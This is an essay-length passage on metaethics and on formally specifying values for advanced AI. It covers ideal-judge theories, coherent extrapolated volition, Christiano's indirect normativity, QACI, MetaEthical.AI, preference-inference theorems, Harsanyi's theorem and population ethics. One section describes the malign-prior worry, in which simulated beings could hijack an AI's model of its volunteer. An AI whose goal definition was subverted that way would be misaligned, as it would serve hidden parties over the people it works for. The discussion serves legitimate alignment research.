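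The fourth proposal replaces the single judge with the whole of humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggests that the goal of a very powerful AI should be what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. He illustrates this with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so if Fred knew more he would ask for B. Fred also wants to murder Steve. He says this is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred, which he believes is never a reason to kill. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

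Yudkowsky calls the procedure that turns facts about Fred's brain into Fred's volition "the dynamic", and says only that it does "something complicated". He names three ways its result could be unclear. *Spread* means that the extrapolation could come out in several ways. *Muddle* means that a person's wishes conflict, as when he would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Agreement is also a matter of degree, so a strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one in 60%. Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing such preferences.

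He hoped the programmers would only need to write a first version good enough to work out which procedure people would prefer to it. He conceded that different first versions might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, but he accepted this as long as people ended up in "a Nice Place to Live". This may be a sensible attitude for an engineer, but the test for an acceptable outcome then depends on an undefined value word, "Nice".

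### Why idealise at all?

The philosopher David Enoch doubts that anyone who defines value by people's responses has a good reason to improve those responses first. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out Enoch's argument and replies to it. Enoch compares the improved judge to a watch. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it noon, a flat battery could not make the reading wrong. If our approval makes acts right, it is likewise unclear what could be wrong with our approval as it stands. A theory based on actual approval avoids this objection but gives absurd verdicts, such as that the nurse should give the penicillin. Using ideal approval instead gives better verdicts, but the natural reason for trusting an ideal judge is that she is better at detecting what is right independently of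 her approval.

A defender might point out that people who are unsure what is good look for more information and try to imagine their options more vividly. Enoch replies that they do so because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value to find. He concedes that his argument does not defeat someone who wants to revise ordinary moral thinking instead of describing it. This concession is large because, as Sobel notes, many defenders of idealisation have presented their theories as revisions.

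Sobel's own answer is an analogy with testing ice cream. A careful tester cleans her palate between flavours and makes sure she is about equally hungry each time, so that she reacts to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used beforehand. These precautions make sense even if no flavour is objectively the best. In the same way, the judge needs information so that she can respond to what an option would really be like.

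This seems to me a good answer where C consists of information, and Sobel offers it mainly to defend theories about what is good for a person. But it doesn't explain why Firth's observer has to be dispassionate or disinterested, since a furious man may know exactly what his revenge would be like and want it all the more.

### How the order of arguments can change the result

Yudkowsky conceded in 2008 that the order of the arguments might affect which values a person settles on. An invented case shows how this can happen.

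Anna begins with two beliefs, that suffering is bad and that saving lives is good. She accepts the conclusion of an argument if and only if it is consistent with everything she already believes, and she never gives up a belief. She will hear two arguments. The conclusion of the first is that we should always do whatever produces the most total welfare. The conclusion of the second is that we must never kill an innocent person, even if doing so would produce more welfare. Each conclusion is consistent with Anna's starting beliefs, but the two contradict each other in a case where killing one innocent person would save five others and produce the most welfare.

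| Order in which Anna hears the arguments | After the first | After the second | Killing one to save five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, then rights | She accepts the welfare principle | She rejects the rights principle | Required |
| Rights, then welfare | She accepts the rights principle | She rejects the welfare principle | Forbidden |

Both endpoints are stable, because hearing either argument again would change nothing. At both, Anna knows the same facts, has heard the same arguments and has consistent beliefs. The phrase "what Anna would approve of after hearing all the arguments" therefore does not pick out one answer.

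A different rule for learning does not automatically solve the problem. If Anna always gave up the older of two conflicting beliefs, she would side with whichever argument she heard last, and would change her mind each time she heard the other one again. If she waited until she had heard both arguments and then weighed them, the order would not matter, but someone would have to specify how much weight each argument gets.

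Order does not always matter, even under the original rule. Suppose Anna is already certain that a surgeon must not kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others. That belief contradicts the welfare principle, so she will reject the principle whenever she hears it and end up accepting strict rights in either order.

Real people are less rigid than Anna. Lukas Gloor, who defends moral anti-realism, suggests a milder version of the effect in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. A person may become more attached to her principles each time she brings them into balance with her judgements about particular cases, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. An argument she meets early would then have an advantage over one she meets late, though the later argument could still persuade her.

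### Who chooses the procedure?

Anna's two endpoints would be harmless if we could determine which order, or which rule for learning, was the proper one. In an essay that Gloor quotes, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers three possible ways to determine this and finds problems with all of them. He had long regarded some version of the ideal-judge view as his best guess about metaethics.

We might look for a procedure that is best regardless of what the person thinks of it, and full information is the obvious candidate. Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself, whose mind would have to be vastly larger than any human mind. This version might tell him that the best world is full of tiny mirrors passing light around in patterns whose value it cannot explain to him. Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies. He asks whether his enlarged self has seen something precious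 or gone wrong, and no further fact seems to settle the question. He raises the same doubt about an imaginary novel that contains no falsehoods but turns its altruistic readers into egoists. Someone has to decide whether the idealised person has read it. If facts alone can't tell us what to want for its own sake, as Hume thought, then having all the facts won't resolve a conflict between two things we want for their own sake.

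Another possibility is to let the person's present attitudes decide how her judgement should be improved. But she may be as divided about that as she is about everything else. We would also have to assume that her views about the procedure can't be wrong, even though she might well give up a procedure if she learned that it would make her abandon something she loves.

The last possibility is to use whatever procedure she would choose if she were idealised. This is circular, like telling a committee that can't agree on how to vote to choose a voting system by using the best voting system. Requiring only that a person endorse the procedure after going through it would be too weak, because a skilled brainwasher could make his victim grateful for the brainwashing.

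Carlsmith calls his remaining objection passivity. Suppose a woman accepts that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets full information. To find out what she should do, she asks what a fully informed person in her position would do. She is that person, so the answer depends on the very decision she wanted it to help her make. Carlsmith grants that a theory based on desires can avoid this loop, since people often just find that they want something. He still thinks that at some point people have to *choose* what to value, and that even if every idealised version of a man were a villain, the man could refuse to follow them.

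The passivity objection doesn't show that the formula is false, because the formula gives a verdict once the woman decides. But that verdict comes from her decision, and C contains no guidance on how to make it.

### Several defensible endpoints

Gloor concludes that morality is underdetermined. In *I'm an anti-realist because I think morality is underdetermined*, he accepts that some moral facts exist in a weak sense, and he expects experts to agree on some self-evident principles. Beyond those, he thinks they would still disagree even if they could consult a superintelligent oracle, because there are several defensible ways to turn an idea like "doing good impartially" into a complete theory. He compares this to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter are both fit, neither is wrong about what fitness is, and a person who knows this can still train wholeheartedly for the marathon.

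Gloor supports this view by describing what ideal reflection might involve. He imagines a person with a comfortable house by a lake, an AI advisor that knows every school of philosophy, and simulations in which copies of her meet ideas in a different order. Even there, he argues, she would constantly have to use her own judgement. Years alone could distort her thinking, but any companions would influence her. If the outside world stood still while she thought, she would no longer feel the urgency that leads many people to devote their lives to a cause. She would also have to decide whether to trust a much more intelligent version of herself. Gloor asks why someone qualified to make all these decisions in advance should not also form some moral convictions in advance.

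This is a persuasive reason to expect some underdetermination, but it does not establish how much. The differences between one house by a lake and another might affect only minor questions.

A commenter suggested to Gloor that ideal judges might converge on the indeterminacy itself, all agreeing that nothing ranks certain options. Gloor instead expects some experts to stay undecided and others to commit themselves to different views within the range that morality leaves open. These two pictures may be closer than they look. The marathon runner can agree with the sprinter about which kinds of training count as getting fit. If moral experts were equally tolerant, they would agree about what is permissible even while living by different views. Every ideal judge might then tell the father who can pay for his mother's home or his daughter's college that he may do either, although half of them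 would choose the home. But people who believe in strict rights do not usually regard killing one person to save five as permissible, even for those who hold other views.

### What if the judges disagree?

One response is to count an act as right if every suitably improved judge would approve of it, and wrong if every one of them would disapprove. Both versions of Anna would pull a drowning child out of a pond, and neither would poison a well for fun. They disagree about killing one person to save five, so the definition doesn't settle that case. This reflects their disagreement accurately and is probably useful, but it means the function no longer covers every case. We also need to specify which judges are suitable. If we include victims of brainwashing, there may be no act that every judge approves of, and we have not yet found a way to exclude them without making a value judgement.

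Yudkowsky at first proposed a more lenient rule, under which the AI would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, he thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason not to destroy existing cheesecakes.

Another option is to let each person choose the procedure that defines "right" for them. This imposes no alien standard on anyone, which is attractive if the aim is to help a person get what she wants, but it is much weaker as a definition of morality. The stubborn man whom no argument can move would choose a procedure that leaves him as he is, and he could never be mistaken about what is right. The function would also take the person who chose the procedure as a second input, so it would no longer be a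 one-place function.

In 1994, Smith hoped that rational people would converge, so the problem would not arise. He pointed out that moral argument had helped to end disagreements that once seemed permanent, such as the one over slavery. Sobel finds this hope insufficiently supported, and history does seem to be weak evidence for it. Countries trade with and conquer each other and copy each other's laws, so they can reach the same view without reasoning their way to it.

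### What would count as evidence of convergence?

Agreement between groups that had little contact would be better evidence, especially if they began with different views and their agreement grew as they learned more. Knowing the causes of existing disputes would also help. If two people disagree about prison sentences only because they disagree about whether prison deters crime, more facts should bring them together. If they agree about deterrence and every other relevant fact, and each can state the other's argument well, but they still disagree about sentences, that counts against convergence.

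Anna's case suggests a more direct test. Researchers could give many people the same moral arguments in random orders and compare their views after a day, a month and a year. If the differences between orders shrank as people thought longer, that would support convergence, and if they persisted or grew, that would count against it. No experiment could make people closely resemble Firth's observer or Carlsmith's enlarged self, so applying either result to those ideals would mean extrapolating from modest improvements to extreme ones.

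Even if all the idealised judges agreed, we could still doubt that they were right. Gloor imagines a candy so delicious that many people who taste it would give up all their other values to eat more. If it had that effect on everyone, and C included tasting it, every idealised judge would agree that candy matters most.

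## Has anyone written the definition out in full?

Anyone who defines "right" as what an improved judge would approve of has to specify the improvement. Philosophers have used ordinary phrases for this, such as "fully informed". A few AI researchers have tried to write the whole definition in mathematics or code. They wanted a goal for a machine, so they mostly define utility, a number for how good things are, rather than "right". But their definitions have the same structure as the philosophers', and are exact enough that we can see where someone has to make a disputable choice.

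### A person at an unlimited computer

The best-known attempt is *A formalization of indirect normativity*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012). "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for defining a goal by a process that would find it, instead of stating the goal directly. Christiano wrote out such a process in three parts, which he called H, T and U.

H is a mathematical model of one volunteer. Researchers collect a lot of data about this person, such as brain scans, and define H as the simplest model that fits the data. The definition is supposed to specify H even if nobody can find it.

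T is a computer with unlimited speed and memory, and defining it requires no new theory. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, posted on LessWrong, Christiano explained that one could use a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, or a formal specification of the programming language Python running with unlimited memory.

The definition then gives H, the modelled person, access to the computer T. She can run any program, build herself a pleasant place to live, create colleagues, simulate whole worlds and think for as long as she likes. When she has finished, she enters a number, U. The AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

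An AI could affect the number that a hypothetical person types, because she can use T to simulate our world, including the AI, and choose her number according to what the AI does there. An AI that understood this would expect a higher number if it acted in ways she approved of.

No one could ever carry out this computation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay on a personal blog, compares U to the number of primes below some astronomically large number, which is easy to define but impossible to calculate in practice. Christiano hoped that an AI could still form reasonable beliefs about U, as people can. For example, we can be fairly sure that the person at the keyboard would give a low number to a world in which the AI tortured people.

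A commenter on LessWrong challenged this with an example. Suppose we replace the volunteer's brain scans with a cryptographic hash of them, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and add an instruction to search all possible data until something matches the fingerprint. With unlimited computing power the search succeeds, so the new definition picks out the same H and U. We can still say that torture is probably bad according to U, because we know whose brain it was. An AI that had only the text of the definition could not work this out. Christiano replied that the AI could learn about people by watching or asking them. The example still shows that a definition can fail the test of explicitness, because it can determine every verdict while giving its reader almost no help in finding one.

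### What Christiano's definition leaves open

The first disputable choice is the word "simplest". The usual measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest program that produces the data, which depends on the programming language. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu notes that the shortest known program for the Game of Life, a set of rules for switching the cells of a grid on and off, takes 6 bytes in one language and 96 in another. Changing the language can alter program lengths only by a bounded amount, but the bound can be large, so the choice of language might decide which model of the volunteer is selected.

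A worse problem is that the shortest program that predicts a person may not be a model of that person. Xu lists several programs that would predict what someone types next. One simulates her and her immediate surroundings, another simulates the Earth, and another simulates the universe from its beginning and then picks out her typing. The measure ignores how long a program takes to run, and the starting state of the universe may be much simpler to describe than one adult brain, so the program that simulates everything could well be the shortest. Christiano (2011) raised this difficulty in *Hazards for formal specifications*, a few months before he published his own definition. If H is a whole universe with a pointer to one keyboard in it, it is unclear what it means to take H out of its surroundings and put it in front of T.

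Xu also considers a stranger possibility, that the shortest program might simulate another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. They could predict the volunteer accurately for as long as the data lasted, and then make "her" type whatever suited them. People still dispute whether this makes sense. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the objection that nobody can compute a prediction based on all possible programs, so beings inside one of those programs could not work out exactly where their influence would count. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a former sceptic describes partly coming round to the worry. Christiano's first step has a weakness however this dispute is resolved, because nothing guarantees that "the simplest model that fits the data" and "the volunteer" refer to the same thing.

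Even if they do, someone must still decide which person to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Its writer is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which seems a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But our sympathy for people who suffer probably depends on being able to suffer ourselves, which seems a reason to keep it in. A programmer who chooses whether to include hunger is making a moral decision, though it may look like a technical one.

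The setting might also change the person. One of Christiano's readers asked him to imagine being kidnapped, shut in a box and told to spend the rest of his life on a question such as "Should we cure Brad of cancer?" The reader thought Christiano might grow resentful and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would begin by making herself comfortable and finding company. He added that she would soon realise she was in a hypothetical situation, which might change her views on how much people in hypothetical situations matter. Another reader asked what would happen if people's real values were partly selfish. The modelled person might then use her number to make the AI serve her, in her imaginary world, and neglect the rest of us.

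U could even be undefined, because if she starts a program that never ends, she may never get to type a number. Christiano considered a safeguard that would stop any program after, say, a million years. But he wanted her to be able to run calculations of any length eventually, which rules out a fixed limit, and no general method can tell in advance which programs will end.

Christiano told his readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values, "but at least it is pinned down precisely", so that people could state their objections concretely. About ten years later he proposed a different definition and explained his concerns about the old one. He mainly doubted whether an AI capable of gaining power would be able to reason about such an abstract number. He was also uneasy about relying on hypothetical people very unlike any real ones, who might reach bad conclusions, or at least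 conclusions different from ours.

In the newer version, a person today delegates her judgement to someone living slightly later in a future that the AI might bring about, who can delegate to someone later still. Ideally these people just say how they want their own world to go. Christiano saw a weakness in this version too. Someone who realises that things went wrong before her time may keep quiet, because she would not exist in a corrected history.

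### A different question in the file

Tamsin Leake, of the research organisation Orthogonal, has proposed a definition called the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), which requires much less of the person. Suppose that, on one real occasion, a woman receives a file containing a question, thinks about it for a day and saves her answer in another file. The definition refers to the answer she would have saved if the first file had contained a different question.

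Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, wrote this out as mathematics and believed that they had filled in most of the critical details. In outline, to find the answer to a new question *q*:

1. Consider every world that a program could generate, and give each one a weight, with more weight for simpler worlds.
2. In each world, locate the question file and the answer file.
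3. Put *q* in place of the original question, keep everything else the same, and let the world run to the end of the day.
4. Read the answer file.

The result is a weighted collection of answers to *q*. The first question would ask the woman for a rule that scores the AI's actions. She probably couldn't write one in a day, so she could reply with her notes and a further question for herself to answer in another version of the same day. The chain continues until one of the answers is a finished rule, and the AI's goal is to score as highly as possible by that rule. In *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*, Leake groups some of the work on the proposal under the heading of carrying out a long reflection, or Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

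This addresses part of Christiano's unease, since nobody in the chain spends centuries in a place unlike any on Earth. But each version of the woman knows only what the previous one wrote down. If a tired version summarises an argument badly, later versions inherit the bad summary. The order in which she takes up the arguments could also matter as much as it did for Anna.

The hardest step is locating the files. A world described by physics contains particles or fields, none of which is labelled "question". In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, Leake uses a function called a "carver", which splits a world into a piece of data and everything else. The carver also returns a way to extract a piece of data "in the same way" from other worlds, and a way to put different data back.

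The phrase "in the same way" is the difficult part. Suppose the question sits at position 5,000 on the woman's hard disk and is also the file she opened at nine o'clock. Both descriptions are true of it in the actual world. In a world where her computer stored the file elsewhere, "the data at position 5,000" might be part of a holiday photograph. Leake expects most carvings to return garbage in other worlds. The hope is that a carving that works for the question and the answer together would succeed often enough to be distinguishable from the garbage. This is a conjecture about an enormous collection of functions. If it is false, the formula will still return a result, but one that has little to do with what the woman would have written.

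Even if it is true, nothing in the formula refers to morality. One defender of QACI said that if the people answering the questions wanted to fill the universe with diamonds, the procedure would produce an AI that did so. He meant this as a point in its favour, because it shows that the method is general. For anyone who wants a definition of "right", it means that all the moral content comes from whoever answers the questions.

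### Reading values off the brain

Christiano and Leake both leave the moral thinking to a modelled person. In *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong contributor, objected that Christiano had formalised only the outsourcing of the problem and left "all the details of how value extrapolation is actually performed" unspecified. He compared the proposal to a line of code that calls a function named "ask agent to solve this problem". Porter wanted researchers to find out how humans make decisions, idealise that procedure by its own standards, and give the result to a machine.

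June Ku has tried to write out roughly such a definition in a project called MetaEthical.AI. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku, 2019) describes it as "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, which no real computer could run, and Ku similarly assumes unlimited computation. The definition takes as input a complete causal model of the world, including the workings of the adult human brains in it, and then proceeds in four stages.

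First, the definition assigns each brain a decision algorithm, which consists of beliefs, values and rules for choosing. The algorithm has to match the brain's causal structure, so that each step in one corresponds to a step in the other. Among the algorithms that match, the definition favours those that describe the person's behaviour in the fewest symbols and those that make her out to be as reasonable as possible.

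The next step is to give the symbols meaning, because an algorithm that contains a symbol for "pain" is no use until we know that the symbol stands for pain. Ku starts with sense data, which refer only to their own occurrence, and combines them using logic and causation to build references to outside things.

The next step is to work out what each person would value if she were rational. People have standards for deciding what to value, and even for deciding how to decide. Ku's procedure finds these standards in the algorithm and applies them to the person's own values. Because the standards come from the person's own brain, Ku's definition is much closer than Christiano's to Yudkowsky's 2008 account.

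Finally, a social welfare function, a rule for turning many people's values into one, combines the results into a single goal for the AI.

Ku released all this as working code in the language of set theory, and challenged critics to find a function in it that nobody would know how to compute. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* announced a more readable version, a detailed outline. The work is impressive as explicit metaethics because its four stages turn Yudkowsky's suggestion that "right" names a computation in the brain into something others can check line by line.

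Ku's definition involves disputable choices at every stage. He has to decide how to weigh charity against compression, and which brains to include. He includes only adult human brains, so children and animals count only so far as adults care about them. The idealisation also depends on people having fundamental standards definite enough to yield an answer. A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* doubted this. He thought that people's moral views owe a great deal to the status games they are caught up in, and that their fundamental standards settle very little. Some of these games may make people want to protect their present views from further reflection. Following that wish would preserve whatever views the games had produced, while overriding it would require a standard from somewhere else. The commenter preferred Christiano's definition because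 it depends on fewer metaethical positions.

Other commenters raised a more technical problem with the last stage. Ku's version only ranks outcomes, so it shows that a person prefers A to B and B to C, but not by how much. Suppose a council can build a bypass on either of two routes. Ten residents slightly prefer the northern route because it shortens their drive by a minute, and one strongly prefers the southern route because the northern one goes through her house. The rankings show only that ten people prefer north and one prefers south, which would also be true if the ten stood to lose their houses and the one to save a minute. Rankings are also not enough when there is risk. To choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, we need to know whether B is nearer to A or to C. Ku could measure strength of preference instead, but then she would need a way to compare it between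 people. Impossibility theorems limit what any rule for combining preferences can achieve, and choosing among the rules is partly a moral matter.

### One choice, three explanations

The first of Ku's stages, like Yudkowsky's account, depends on how the facts about a brain determine what its owner wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that one natural way of determining this fails. In this method, an observer watches what someone does and looks for the simplest explanation in terms of her desires and her skill in pursuing them.

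They represent the desires by a reward function *R*, which gives each option a number for how much she wants it. A planner *p* represents how she chooses. It turns any reward function into a policy, a rule that fixes what she does in every situation. A pair (*p*, *R*) explains the policy π that the observer sees whenever *p*(*R*) = π.

Suppose a woman who is offered tea or coffee takes tea. Here are three explanations:

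| Explanation | How much she wants each (*R*) | How she chooses (*p*) | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Takes what she wants most | Tea |
| Perverse | Tea 0, coffee 1 | Takes what she wants least | Tea |
| Indifferent | Tea 0, coffee 0 | Takes tea, whatever she wants | Tea |

Watching her for longer would not help, even if we learned what she would do in every possible situation. Under the competent explanation, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else. Under the perverse explanation, she gets 0 for what she does and 1 for anything else, and she aims for the lowest reward. Under the indifferent explanation, she follows her policy and has no desires at all. Any desires are compatible with her behaviour, because some planner would ignore them and still produce that behaviour.

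Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out that someone always picks what she likes least, because that explanation is at most a few symbols longer than the shortest possible one. Let *n* be the length of the shortest program for her policy. The competent explanation needs that program and a few extra symbols, meaning "reward whatever the policy does" and "take the highest". The perverse explanation adds a minus sign and changes "highest" to "lowest". The indifferent explanation needs only the policy and a reward of zero. All three therefore have a length of *n* plus a small constant. No explanation can be much shorter than *n*, because anyone who has *p* and *R* can compute the policy from them, so a much shorter pair would give us a program for the policy shorter than *n*, which is already the minimum.

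The true account of the woman is probably longer. It would have to separate her love of tea from her forgetfulness, her impatience and her habit of copying her sister, which is extra information that her policy doesn't contain. So an observer who looks for the simplest explanation may well miss the right one.

This matters for morality because we need the same distinction, between wanting a different outcome and failing to get the one you want, to tell different values from moral mistakes. Yudkowsky counted 1,959 as a wrong answer to 19 times 103. We could also say that the woman who gave it correctly computed a different function, one that gives 1,959 for those two numbers. Her behaviour fits both descriptions. We prefer the first, perhaps because she would accept the correction, but that assumes that what she accepts on reflection shows what she was computing all along. A contributor to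 *a test for those who propose to "extract" or "extrapolate" our preferences* went further and argued that physics contains no preferences, so ascribing one to a brain is always an interpretation.

Some readers thought the theorem proved too little to be of interest. In the discussion of *humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a forum post on the same thesis, one reader objected that the agents in the proof are less like people than a thermostat is. A thermostat has a recognisable goal, and that goal is part of its mechanism, since turning the dial changes what it does. This is a reasonable objection to looking only at behaviour. Ku's definition also takes account of the brain's internal workings, which does seem to rule out explaining a person as indifferent when their brain plainly stores and compares values for tea and coffee.

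But the brain's wiring does not rule out the perverse explanation. Suppose the woman's brain stores a strong signal for tea and a weak one for coffee, and another circuit selects the stronger signal. We can read a strong signal as "wanted" and the circuit as choosing the best option, or a strong signal as "unwanted" and the circuit as choosing the worst. Both readings fit the wiring at every step. Ku's requirement of charity excludes the second because it makes the woman out to be a lunatic. That is surely right, but charity is an assumption about how we ought to interpret people, and we did not find it in the wiring. We also have to be careful how much charity we apply. A very charitable reading of a smoker is that she wants to smoke and does so efficiently, while a slightly less charitable one is that she wants to stop and keeps failing.

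Armstrong and Mindermann expected that such assumptions would be needed. They point out that people constantly judge each other irrational and often agree in these judgements, which would be hard to explain unless people shared some assumptions about what others want. They proposed to write these assumptions down. Given a planner and a reward function, one could even define manipulation as pushing a person into situations where her actions serve her own desires very badly. This definition would cover Yudkowsky's machine that makes people crave iron atoms, provided we used the desires they had before the machine changed them.

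Shared assumptions make the interpretation much less arbitrary, but we are likely to lack them in the cases where we most need them. When a woman refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, some observers think she is acting on her deepest values, while others think a false belief is keeping her from the life she wants.

The theorem does not apply in the same way to Christiano's definition or to QACI, because they require only a prediction of what a person would type, not a description of what anyone wants. The drawback is that the person's mistakes count too. If Christiano's volunteer enters 0.2 when she meant 0.9, then U is 0.2.

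### What exactness achieved

Writing these definitions out was worth the trouble. Nobody could have devised the hash example, or noticed that the number might not exist, while the definition consisted of phrases like "what we would want if we knew more". Critics of the exact versions can say which step goes wrong and how, and an author can repair that step without changing the others.

This precision did not make the definitions correct. If we replace Christiano's volunteer with the stubborn man whom no argument can move, the mathematics is just as precise, but the result may be a different number. Nothing in the formula determines which person we should use. To choose, we would have to decide whose judgement about what is good we trust, using the moral sense that the definition was meant to replace.

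## Can a few general principles settle every case?

Most moral theorists take a more direct approach than Christiano, Leake or Ku. They look for principles that would let anyone who knows the facts work out the verdict, and they hope a few will be enough, as a few axioms are for Euclid's geometry.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best case for this hope comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published a theorem in 1955 that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, consider a strong candidate for the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory. It concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, it has three main assumptions:

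1. What is good for each person follows expected utility theory. We can give every outcome a number, its utility for her, so that one prospect is at least as good for her as another exactly when its average utility, weighted by probability, is at least as high.
2. Moral goodness follows expected utility theory too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally. If it is also better for someone, it is morally better.

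It follows that the moral value of an outcome is a weighted sum of its utilities for the people concerned:

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ is the outcome's utility for the first person, and *w*₁ is a positive number that fixes how much her utility counts.

The assumptions lead to a sum of each person's good, even though none of them mentions adding one person's good to another's. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether doctors treat two patients, Lena and Marco, or neither. Now suppose the coin toss instead decides which one of them the doctors treat. Each patient has an even chance of treatment either way, so by the third assumption the two prospects are equally good. By the second assumption, the average value of treating both and treating neither must then equal the average value of treating only Lena and treating only Marco. If we set the value of treating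 neither at 0, the value of treating both equals the value of treating only Lena plus the value of treating only Marco.

People who care about equality may object, because the first coin always leaves the patients equal and the second never does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention critics who accept the third assumption when the outcomes are certain but reject it when there is risk. Expected utility theory also requires that any two prospects can be compared. If nothing in morality ranks a mother's home against a daughter's college, the second assumption does not hold for the father's choice between them, so the theorem does not apply to it.

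Even if we accept all the assumptions, the formula has two gaps. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't supply them. The unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we could multiply all of Lena's utilities by ten without changing what is good for her, but we would then have to divide her weight by ten. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) adds that more than one set of weights may fit, unless we also assume that for each person there are two prospects that differ in value for her alone. We can justify equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. But to use this principle we have to be able to compare different people's welfare, which was also the difficulty for the council choosing a bypass route.

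The other gap concerns welfare. The proof works whether what is good for Lena is pleasure, getting what she wants or something else. Utility also need not rise in proportion to welfare. If utility is the square root of welfare, two people with 5 units of welfare each have a total utility of about 4.5, while two people with 10 and 0 have about 3.2. The equal outcome is then better, although total welfare is the same. The economist Amartya Sen objected on these grounds that the theorem does not establish utilitarianism by itself, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree. A utilitarian also needs the claim that a prospect is exactly as good for a person as the average welfare it offers her. That claim implies that staking all her welfare on a double-or-nothing bet would be just as good for her as keeping it, which is hard to believe.

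### How adding people leads to the repugnant conclusion

Harsanyi's theorem compares outcomes for a fixed group of people. But many choices affect how many people will ever live, and for these choices some principles that look as harmless as Harsanyi's turn out to conflict. The best-known example is the mere addition paradox, which Parfit published in 1984. Suppose we measure welfare on a scale where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and compare three populations:

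- A is 1,000 people at welfare 100.
- A+ is the same 1,000 people at 100 and another 1,000 at 20.
- B is 2,000 people at 65.

A+ seems no worse than A, because the extra people have lives worth living and their existence harms nobody. B seems better than A+, because it has more total welfare (130,000 against 120,000), a higher average (65 against 60) and no inequality. So B seems better than A, although everyone in B is much worse off than anyone in A.

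We can repeat both steps from B. We add 2,000 people at 13 and compare the result with 4,000 people at 42.25, who again have a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. Each round doubles the population and multiplies welfare per person by 0.65, so the total grows by 30%.

| Rounds | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 65 | 130,000 |
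| 2 | 4,000 | 42.25 | 169,000 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 11.6 | 371,293 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 1.35 | 1,378,585 |

After ten rounds, we have to say that a population of a million people whose lives are barely worth living is better than one of 1,000 people with excellent lives. This is an instance of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population with very high welfare, there is a better one in which everybody's life is barely worth living. Spears and Budolfson's *Repugnant conclusions* cites a 1989 proof by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng that any plausible ranking either implies this conclusion or violates one of the two principles behind the steps.

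Someone who ranks populations by average welfare can refuse to move from A to A+, because the average falls from 100 to 60. But adding ten tortured people at −100 to A lowers the average only to about 98, so on this view it would be better to add them than the 1,000 people at 20, whose lives are worth living. Another response is to leave A and A+ unranked, so that A+ is neither worse than A nor at least as good. B could then be better than A+ without being better than A, and Parfit later defended an answer of this kind by appealing to imprecision. Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, names J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare and Torbjörn Tännsjö among them.

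### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

Gustaf Arrhenius, a Swedish philosopher, has proved several theorems that make the conflict more general. The simplest, as stated by Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, is that no complete ranking of populations can meet all of these conditions:

- *Quality.* There is an equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population, however large, in which everyone has very low positive welfare.
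- *Inequality aversion.* Take any group of well-off people, any lower level of welfare and any level in between. If the group at the lower level is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone in both groups to have the level in between.
- *Egalitarian dominance.* If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them has the same welfare and is better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.
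- *Dominance addition.* Raising the welfare of everyone who exists and adding people with lives worth living does not make things worse.

To see the conflict, suppose that the population guaranteed by the quality condition is 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 100, and that a welfare of 1, 2 or 3 counts as very low.

1. Raise the 1,000 people to 101 and add a huge number of people at 1. By dominance addition, the result is not worse than the original population. In a complete ranking, that makes it at least as good.
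2. By inequality aversion, if we added enough people, it is at least as good for everyone in the enlarged population to have 2.
3. By egalitarian dominance, it is better still for everyone in it to have 3.
4. So a population with very low welfare is better than the original 1,000 people. The quality condition says that this is impossible.

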